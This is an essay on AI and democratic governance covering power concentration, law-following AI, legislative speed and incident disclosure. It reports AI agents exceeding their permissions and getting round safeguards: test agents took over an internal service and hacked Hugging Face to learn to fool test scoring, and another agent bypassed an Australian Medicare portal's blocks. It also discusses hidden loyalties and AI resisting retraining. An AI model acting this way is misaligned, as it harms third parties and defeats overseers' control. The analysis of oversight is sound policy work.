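AI could also threaten liberty by making the state too weak. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use the idea of a "narrow corridor", which they take from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Liberty survives in the corridor, where the state and society are strong enough to restrain each other. On one side is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates society. On the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state that cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights. (Thomas Hobbes used the biblical sea monster's name for the all-powerful state.)

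Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. This supports the idea that rulers' dependence on workers protected liberal institutions. AI might remove this protection and also make control easier, since software could watch every camera continuously instead of an official reviewing recordings after a crime.

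Cheap monitoring would also let a state enforce every minor rule. In 2022 an American regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same, and police usually ignore it. Full enforcement might push legislators to fix bad laws, as the paper notes, but until they did, people would lose the leniency that makes many of those laws tolerable.

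AI agents could also weaken the state by helping people create false identities, hide money in complex financial structures or overwhelm officials with the volume of their activity. Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the paper, had already emphasised this danger in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He argues that individual rights historically depended on strong central governments that could collect taxes and apply impersonal laws. Switzerland can leave much to its cantons because they share an effective legal order. In Afghanistan, a weak state let the Taliban offer order on repressive terms.

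Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because companies adopt it faster and constitutions restrict only the government. If AI could detect lies reliably, for example, the American police still could not force suspects to testify against themselves. An employer, however, might secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face, which would make the existing ban on compulsory lie-detector tests hard to enforce. He also warns that governments may respond to their weakness with a totalitarian clampdown, so a country could pass from one side of the corridor to the other.

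A study that Hammond cites gives some reason to expect a stronger state instead. As railways and telegraphs spread across the United States between 1817 and 1905, politicians could monitor distant officials more easily, and the federal bureaucracy grew. AI might have the same effect on agencies that learn to use it well. But a government could easily gain the ability to watch its citizens without being able to control the companies that supply the AI.

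The corridor is a metaphor and cannot show how close a country is to either edge, because nobody can measure the power of a state and of its society on the same scale. It is useful in practice because it separates a government's competence from its authority. For example, a government can become more competent by hiring engineers to inspect AI systems without giving a president power to rule by decree.

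### One project or several competing developers

Some people who want to win an AI race favour centralising development of the most advanced AI in a single project under government direction. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares how one such project and several competing projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

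A single project would end the race between Western companies. However, regulation could also moderate that race, and competition sometimes encourages companies to expose each other's safety failures. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Combining all Western chips might increase the American lead and leave more time for safety, but bureaucracy might reduce that lead, and China might respond by centralising its own work or blockading Taiwan. The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and better government protection, but rivals would try harder to break in, and perhaps sooner.

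The effect on power is easier to predict. With one project, there would be no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose abuses or find hidden loyalties. The project would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals, so the public would have less access to advanced AI. It would also be closer to the government, if only because one president can supervise one project more closely than five. The government could write limits into the project's rules, but Hadshar and Davidson point out that the government could later abandon those limits more easily than companies can escape competition. They conclude, with great uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

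The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* sets out similar worries in a deliberately one-sided way, but concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. Having several AI projects protects liberty only if they remain independent and roughly equal in capability. Five companies that all obeyed one president's secret instructions would offer little more protection than one. Rough equality is also harder to maintain when AI improves quickly, because a competitor four months behind then has a larger gap to close.

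Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) examines what would happen if the first project to build AGI gained such a large lead that it became, in effect, a world government. It considers a private company the least likely to reach that position, because the company's own government could watch it and take control by force. A government project would have no higher authority over it, though other countries might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips.

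The note argues that this scenario, if it is a real possibility, strengthens the case for a project that several democracies govern together, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They would sign a temporary agreement and renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could outvote the rest by creating millions of digital citizens.

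This does not flatly contradict the earlier preference for several projects, because the 2026 note sets other considerations aside and addresses how to limit the damage if one project wins. But a sufficiently powerful project could ignore the voting shares and time limits the note proposes. These rules would be more credible if each member kept something the project needed, such as some of its chips, and could withdraw it. The note also predicts that a government would intervene if a private company seemed about to build AGI first, and the resulting project would begin in haste and without other countries. Legislatures that want checks on such a project would therefore do better to design them before a crisis.

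### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces officials who could refuse an order, developers could train it to refuse as well. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to. This would matter most for agents working for the government, which might otherwise become "AI henchmen". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, partly does this. It requires Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this with a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But it covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

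Some of the worst abuses in earlier crises were formally lawful, so an AI that carried out every formally lawful order would not have prevented them. It would have helped to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast and to enforce the German decree of February 1933. If the AI instead applied its own view of constitutional rights, it would in effect act as a court on questions that divide judges, as Trump's emergency tariffs did.

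A narrower rule would have AI refuse only acts that attack the checks themselves, such as cancelling an election without legal authority, defying a final court judgment, hiding a programme from the legislators entitled to see it or secretly changing the loyalties of other AI systems. Judges would decide disputes about other orders. This rule would not have stopped the internment, but it would protect people's means of challenging and ending such a policy.

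At present, the developer usually writes the rule and can change it without asking anyone, and a government might ask for a version of the AI without the rule. A legislature could instead set a minimum standard for AI used by the army, the police and other agencies. A later majority could repeal the standard, but would have to do so in public.

Dickens thinks a superintelligence could protect liberal democracy only if it also resisted attempts to change that purpose. Its designers would then be unable to correct their mistakes, and the AI might prevent people from replacing liberal democracy with something better. The AI could instead refuse unlawful orders but accept retraining, though whoever controls the training could then remove the refusal. Control over retraining would therefore have to be divided, for instance by requiring the developer, a court and a legislative committee to approve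 any change to the rule against following unlawful orders. The AI could also protect the procedures citizens use to change their institutions, without permanently protecting any particular institution.

Checking that a system follows the rule is harder than writing the rule. Tests can show that a model refuses thousands of unlawful orders, but they can't rule out a hidden loyalty that only a rare signal would activate. Developers also make versions without the usual refusals to test dangerous capabilities. Inspectors therefore need to know which version each agency is running and who can use the unrestricted ones.

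An agency could also require models from several developers to approve its most dangerous actions, which would restore some of the independence that human officials had. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter, and any one of them can block an order. If those risks are independent, the chance that all three are disloyal is 0.1%. But if each model also wrongly refuses 5% of lawful orders, at least one will block a lawful order about 14% of the time, and a government facing an attack would be strongly tempted to switch the check off.

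## Speed of decision and democratic process

A government that bypasses a court or legislature in a crisis usually says there was no time to consult it. Whether that is true depends on the kind of decision. Reacting to an incident, such as a cyberattack, takes hours, while changing a law or regulation takes months. Settling what a country wants from AI, including how much risk it will accept to lead, takes years, because people have to form opinions, argue and vote.

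### What elections, legislatures and courts slow down

Democratic institutions hardly slow the reaction to an incident. Police officers and security engineers use powers they already have, so disconnecting a server doesn't require a vote. Courts usually hear the case afterwards, though a judge can act almost as fast as a president. In January 2017, a federal judge in New York halted deportations under Trump's first travel ban one day after Trump signed it.

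Legislatures slow policy changes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills before Congress in mid-September, none with a timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

Procedure only partly explains Congress's delay in regulating AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the delay to a lack of consensus and to Trump's opposition to regulation. A president acting alone would not have produced the rules any sooner, because Trump did not want them. Congress can act very quickly when its members agree. It passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day in March 1933, three days after Roosevelt closed the banks, though most representatives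 voted without seeing the text.

Executive agencies can also be slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air that took three years to change one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. Courts contribute indirectly to such delays, because agencies produce extensive paperwork to defend their rules against lawsuits.

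Elections mainly affect the choice of aims. They make voters wait for a fixed date, but they also force politicians to face a question they might have avoided. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll showed that voters cared about AI but did not show which policy they wanted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

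### The case for an executive acting alone

John Locke wrote in 1689 that a legislature is "usually too numerous, and so too slow" to carry out the laws. A century later, Alexander Hamilton argued for a single president rather than a council because one person can act with more decision, secrecy and speed. Advocates of executive power in an AI crisis likewise argue that because AI moves fast and one person decides faster than an assembly, that person should decide alone.

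In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that liberal thinkers associated each branch of government with a different period of time. Legislators make general rules for the future and need to deliberate slowly, judges look back at what has happened, and the executive deals with the present. This arrangement suited a society that changed slowly enough for a statute to remain relevant for decades. Technology and business now change much faster, so statutes go out of date sooner. Legislators respond by giving the executive broad powers to fill the gaps, and emergency powers become a routine way of governing the economy.

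Scheuerman wants to reform legislatures for a faster society and does not think they must give way. The reforms would include using new technology to help citizens and representatives deliberate. His account fits Trump's tariffs well, since Trump used a vague 1977 statute for a purpose Congress had never approved.

The argument for letting the executive act without the legislature is strongest for decisions that must be made within hours, but its advocates often apply it to policies that will last for years. They also treat the executive as one person. A president can sign an order in a minute, but officials must find out what is happening beforehand and carry out the order afterwards. Bypassing the legislature will not give them information they lack.

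### Do democracies lose wars because they are slow?

The record of democracies in war, where delay can be fatal, suggests that consultation is not a serious handicap. *Democracies at War* (2002), by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, examines wars between states from 1816 to the 1980s, excluding draws. Democracies won 26 of their 34 wars (76%), including 14 of the 15 they started (93%) and 12 of the 19 in which they were the target (63%). Dictatorships won 60% of the wars they started and 34% of those in which they were the target. Democracies still did better after Reiter and Stam adjusted for military strength, allies, terrain and strategy.

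One main explanation for why democracies tend to win wars is that elected leaders expect voters to punish them for a defeat, and open debate exposes bad plans, so leaders start only wars they are likely to win. The other is that soldiers from democracies tend to fight with more initiative. If the first explanation is right, the slow process of deciding whether to fight is an advantage.

Michael Desch disagrees in *Power and Military Effectiveness* (2008). He argues that in many of these victories the democracy was much stronger than its opponent or cared far more about the outcome. In others it had powerful autocratic allies, as in the Second World War, when the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany. Once he sets such cases aside, the type of government seems to make little difference.

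Alexander Downes reran the analysis in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), counting draws and separating states that joined a war later from those involved at the outset. Democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. There are so few cases that adding three draws to the 15 wars that democracies started would lower their success rate from 93% to 78%. Voters can also push a leader into a bad war as well as restrain him. Downes describes how Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 despite doubting that he could win, partly because he feared that withdrawal would wreck his domestic programme.

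Desch and Downes weaken the claim that democracies are better at war, but neither finds that dictatorships are better. Even if the type of government makes no difference to who wins, speed is a poor reason to abandon consultation. Long wars may be an exception. Stam and Scott Bennett found in 1998 that the democratic advantage faded as a war went on and disappeared after about eighteen months. An AI race could last much longer than that. Voters have already shown some impatience with its burdens, passing more than 40 ballot measures in 2026 to restrict data centres.

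These studies compare types of government, not ways of making decisions. Churchill and Roosevelt led democracies but held enormous wartime powers. The results are therefore better evidence about the value of elections and open debate than about how much a legislature should control during a war.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's incident report, and times are in UTC.

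| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal service during a test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | After the agents' activity crashes the service, OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it, rebuilds it and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
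| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | An alert sounds at OpenAI at 12:03. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. |
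| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and independent investigators publish their reports. |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on the attack. |

Only the companies could stop the tests, cut the agents' network access, cancel the stolen credentials and warn the victim, and they had to do so within hours. OpenAI began five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, but that was 22 days after its staff had let the June test continue. No court or legislature caused any of that delay, and even a president with unlimited powers could not have acted sooner on what OpenAI itself had not understood. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

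OpenAI also had not clearly established who may order a halt, a question that constitutions try to settle for governments. Its plan of action includes clarifying who has the right to pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

Legislators had to decide whether developers must report such incidents, who should pay for the damage, and whether the government may order a shutdown. Those decisions could wait at least until investigators had established the facts. In July OpenAI thought its agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. A month later METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, concluded that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked mainly to learn how to fool the scoring software. A law drafted in July to protect test answers would have addressed the wrong problem.

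But waiting for the facts explains only the first few weeks of delay. The Senate hearing came more than a month after the reports. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), it closed without agreement on next steps. More facts would not have settled the main disagreement. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chairs the subcommittee, wanted strict liability for developers, while the White House and the industry preferred voluntary commitments.

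### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, on 12 June 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 568 days later. With METR's January estimate of one doubling of the task horizon every 131 days,

568 ÷ 131 ≈ 4.3 doublings, and 2^4.3 ≈ 20

so the horizon would grow about twentyfold between the vote and the first day on which the Act binds anyone. At the older estimate of 165 days per doubling, there would be 3.4 doublings, or roughly elevenfold growth.

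Legislators caused little of this delay. They passed the bill about three months after its introduction, which is less than one doubling. Governor Kathy Hochul then took twice as long, six months, to negotiate changes and sign it. The bill as passed would have taken effect 90 days after she signed it, but the negotiated version set the date just over a year after her signature. Under the original schedule, the law would have taken effect about 280 days after the vote, even with her six months of negotiation. That is 2.1 doublings instead of 4.3.

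Some of the wait was useful, since companies had to prepare and the state had to set up an office to receive their reports. A twentyfold longer horizon also does not make the Act proportionally less useful, because a duty to report incidents applies to strong models as well as weak ones. But the public goes without the Act's protection in the meantime. The attack on Hugging Face happened during the waiting period, before any duties the Act might have placed on OpenAI took effect.

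### Faster decisions that keep consent

A legislature can be ready for a crisis that lasts hours if it does its slow work beforehand. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends drafting treaties and emergency plans in advance and leaving them dormant until a crisis creates the will to use them. It examines the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19, and concludes that institutions built from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also finds that governments must develop their tools and plans long before they need them.

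Chatham House suggests fixing a plan's scope and main duties early, but building the plan from separate parts so that governments can choose those that suit the crisis. Its model is an American-led draft to phase down a group of industrial gases. That draft was ready years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. Within a country, contingency powers would take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. They would let officials demand data quickly or impose temporary restrictions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency.

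The Kigali example shows that a prepared draft can save months of negotiation, but not that one would work within hours. An automatic trigger also needs someone to confirm that its conditions have been met, and in July 2026 even OpenAI took a week to learn that they had been. That person should preferably not work for the president, but independence has become harder to guarantee since the Supreme Court ruled in June, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress may not shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president.

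Emergency plans drafted in advance preserve democratic consent only if legislators have seen them. Since the 1950s, American presidents have kept draft emergency orders ready to sign and have never published the current ones. Early versions provided for censorship and for detaining people officials considered dangerous. Even a plan that a legislature approved openly may have lost the legislature's support by the time a crisis comes, so each new legislature should vote on it again.

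Another remedy is to delegate one narrow power to the executive for a limited time. The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Congress would decide in advance what the department may do, so it would not have to vote during an attack.

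But narrow powers easily fail to do what they were meant to do. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, yet it would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. The reporting deadline is also too long for a fast attack. A company that noticed a problem on 27 June would have had until 12 July to report it, by which time the agents were inside Hugging Face. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

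A sunset clause would let Congress correct such mistakes, provided its term is short. At 131 days per doubling, a one-year power would come up for renewal after nearly three doublings, and a three-year power after more than eight. But frequent renewals can become routine, as they did with the surveillance powers whose expiry Congress postponed eight times.

Legislators would also decide faster if they had their own experts. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, doubts that the average member of Congress knew much about what was happening in AI. Congress once had its own expert staff at the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s and had well over 100 employees. It closed in 1995 after Congress stopped funding it.

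That office's main studies often took well over a year. An eighteen-month study of AI would span about four doublings, so a new office would have to answer questions as they arose instead of mainly writing long reports. It would struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Its staff would also depend on what the companies chose to tell them unless Congress gave them a right to see the companies' internal records. A majority in Congress that disliked their findings could close the office again.

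AI itself might help courts and legislators keep up. Caputo argues that complex government requires expertise, which makes its decisions hard for outsiders to check. AI tools could translate technical material, find the assumptions on which an agency's conclusion depends, and search huge records with little effort. A judge reviewing the particle limit, for example, could use them to find out which of the 700,000 comments challenged a particular estimate and whether the agency had answered them.

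Agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI, so their overseers will have to examine decisions that AI helped to make. Caputo would require each agency to keep a file on every AI system it uses, recording the system's purpose, tests and changes. If a change to the system were large enough to alter the rule it applies, the agency would have to follow the same public procedure as for a new rule. Judges would base their deference to an agency on whether it had properly audited its AI, rather than on its claim of expertise.

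Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that, after the attack, AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use an openly available model on its own computers. A legislature or court that planned to rely on AI in an emergency would need to test its tools beforehand on the kind of material they would examine.

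Caputo acknowledges that the tools would need testing for each field and that using AI to judge whether an agency is right remains speculative. If the agency and the court use the same company's model, both may make the same mistake. An executive could also use AI to produce records faster than anyone could question them, or to write explanations that pass the court's software checks. The tools can examine only the records they receive and cannot restore redacted details. According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, Hawley complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had "redacted many important details".

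## Transparency when information is secret

Companies and governments often have good reasons to redact a report. A detailed account of how an AI agent broke into a server could help the next attacker. But the server's owner needs to know about the break-in at once, and the public can learn about it without the technical details. Transparency therefore depends on what someone discloses, to whom and when, and a developer can be open with one audience while keeping secrets from another.

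### Who could safely see what

Each audience can do something different with what it learns. Voters can remove a government. Legislators with security clearances can change a law or refuse funding, but they cannot tell the public why. Courts can order a government or a company to stop if someone brings a case. Auditors can compare a company's claims with its records. What rival states learn may reassure them, or they may exploit it.

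The following division is a judgement about what each audience could see without serious risk. No country has adopted it.

| | Public | Cleared legislators | Courts | Auditors | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | No | Only in a dispute about them | No copy, but tests on the developer's computers | No |
| Security details | Only the standard the developer claims to meet | Serious weaknesses | In closed session | Yes | No |
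| Capability results | Yes, without instructions for causing harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the raw data | Same as the public |
| Incidents | Once the victim has fixed the fault | At once if serious | When someone sues | At once | At once if they are the victims |
| Rules of use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Model weights are the easiest case for combining secrecy with oversight, because an overseer can test a model without having a copy. (The weights of open models are already public.) Capability results are harder, because the evidence for them can be dangerous to publish. The finding that a model can help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus is a useful warning to hospitals and legislators, but the transcript that proves it might teach someone how to make the virus.

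The case for secrecy is weakest for rules of use, because citizens cannot object to a rule they have never seen. These rules include whether the police may track protesters with a model, who may order a cyberattack with it, and what its developer has trained it to refuse. The case for secrecy is stronger for a few details, such as the exact pattern of behaviour that triggers an investigation.

A test result that arrives after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it. The US government may now see test results before anyone else outside the company. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, an executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of frontier models and for voluntary government access before release. This gives officials an early warning, but voters don't get one, and legislators depend on the executive to share it.

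### What closed oversight caught and missed

American intelligence agencies offer the longest test of whether people sworn to secrecy can check a secret programme. For almost thirty years a few senior members of Congress supervised the CIA informally. One of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, said in 1956 that there were things about its work he would rather not know. Outsiders exposed the agencies' abuses. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers, and in December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans. A month later the Senate created the Church Committee, which documented the opening of Americans' mail, the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King, and at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro.

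The permanent committees that followed have staff with security clearances and, since 1980, a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed," as the old atomic energy committee had. But a president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress. The surveillance court's weakness is that its judges usually hear only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 they approved nearly 34,000 applications and rejected 11. These figures make the court look more passive than it was. Its chief judge reported that about a quarter of the applications in three months of 2013 changed substantially after judges questioned them.

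The court did catch serious violations. In January 2009 the Justice Department told it that the NSA had been comparing new telephone records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard of suspicion the court had set. For the next six months, Judge Reggie Walton made the agency seek approval for almost every search. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that another programme was collecting up to 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that the agency's handling of them was unconstitutional, and the agency changed its procedures.

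Legislators often knew too little, or could not use what they knew. In 2003 the vice president briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a warrantless wiretapping programme. Rockefeller replied in a handwritten letter that he could not judge the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The public learned of the programme from the New York Times more than two years later. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence in a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was false but could not say so until Edward Snowden's leak three months later.

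The CIA's secret detention programme shows both the value and the limits of congressional oversight. The programme began in 2002, but the agency did not brief the full Senate Intelligence Committee until September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it. The committee's staff later read more than six million pages of records, and its 2014 report concluded that the CIA had repeatedly misinformed Congress. No journalist could have written that report, but it came years after the programme had ended.

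Closed oversight worked best when a court had already set a clear rule and the government admitted breaking it, and worst when the question was whether a programme should exist at all. The surveillance court approved the bulk collection of telephone records in 2006 but published no opinion explaining why until September 2013, after the leak. An appeals court that heard both sides later ruled that the same statute did not authorise the collection. In 2015 Congress let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government on important legal questions, and required the government to review significant opinions for release. Both reforms would suit AI, because a judge who must decide in secret whether a law lets an agency use a model against the country's own citizens should hear someone argue that it does not, and the public should learn what the judge decided even if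 the evidence stays classified.

### Current duties to disclose

| Instrument | Main duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
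| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents without undue delay; give the European Commission information and access on request | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Report audit results to a committee of the company's own board | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Admit an outside assessor on agreed terms | Nobody | None |

The European fine is the only one that would hurt a large company. California's main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so its penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of their revenue. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $1 million in California and $300 million in the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one.

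California's law sets more careful rules for secrecy. Incident reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests, but the public gets an anonymised summary each year. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must say what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can check later whether the developer redacted honestly.

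The argument for outside inspection is that self-reporting cannot reveal what a company has failed to notice or chosen to hide. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, an addition that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out among recent state laws. The White House Accord of September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own. The accord suggests only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

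An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with standing access to a developer's models and internal systems, could see more than any of these authorities. But the company grants this access voluntarily and can withdraw it, and METR's researchers at Anthropic could not publish most of their best evidence. A law could preserve the access under different terms, for example by letting evaluators send unredacted reports to a regulator.

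### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report to Trump and his chief of staff. Its subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the costs of excessive regulation, according to the Hindustan Times. The charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking to the government.

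The Force had already demanded such notice before it adopted the charter. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted twenty visa applications through the department's public website. The next day the Force announced that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that the process "is not optional". PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that the statement included no penalty for failing to disclose. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

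One of the Force's vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Companies may still comply, because few would want to anger an administration that can buy their products or investigate them. However, that pressure depends on the president's goodwill, and he can apply it to one company and spare another. The information also goes only to the executive branch. Congress and the public will see the February report if Trump decides to release it.

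In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with the Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that one of the task force's leaders wants to strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks. Prosecutors can already charge someone who breaks into a computer, but they cannot prosecute a company merely for reporting late unless a law makes that an offence.

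### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI research agent was looking for data on medical spending. A statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, repeatedly blocked the agent, but it found a way around the blocks. The agent read public and non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached any patient's records.

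OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September. It had therefore known about the breach for at least 29 of the 84 days between the breach and the notice.

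Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the prime minister's office heard. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

The table applies three deadlines to the case, counting from 12 August, as if each had been in force and had covered it. The EU deadline of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches comes from a code of practice that OpenAI has signed.

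| Deadline | Latest notice | Days after the breach | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 September | 84 | Services Australia |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 70 | California's emergency services office |
| EU code, 5 days | 17 August | 60 | The EU's AI Office |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 58 | New York State |

None of these rules would clearly have helped Australia. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, and New York's amended law is similar, so a break-in at a statistics website probably falls outside both. The EU's definition of a serious incident is also hard to meet. Even if a report had been required, it would have gone to an authority with no duty to tell the Australian government. The missing rule is an obligation to tell the victim directly, within about three days of the first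 solid evidence.

OpenAI waited because it wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its published policy also allows delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that incidents affecting outsiders go on what the company calls its "Slow Track", although it aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Caution about publishing is reasonable, since other attackers might still be able to exploit the fault, but it is a poor reason not to tell the website's owner, who is the only one able to fix it.

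A notice deadline would still leave up to 55 days in which OpenAI did not know about the breach. Anthropic had a similar delay. On 18 July, one of its test models invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took 72 days to find out and nine more to tell the police. In both cases, better monitoring would save more time than a stricter deadline. The Accord comes closest to requiring it, since signatories promise controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An embedded evaluator might also have found the breach at OpenAI, but the company's review covered billions of runs, far too many for a small team to read. Software that alerted staff whenever an agent got round a block would have had a better chance.

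Australia's own systems also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A legal duty to report would not guarantee speed either. Services Australia must itself report serious breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator. It reported 165 over seven years, but sent 117 of those reports at least 50 days after learning of the breach, according to an official audit cited in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Deadlines need a regulator willing to penalise those who miss them and a named person to receive the reports.

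### Secrecy inside a government project

All these rules assume that private companies develop AI. If the US government took over development, most of the work would be classified, and the staff would be the first, and perhaps the only, people to notice a danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea.

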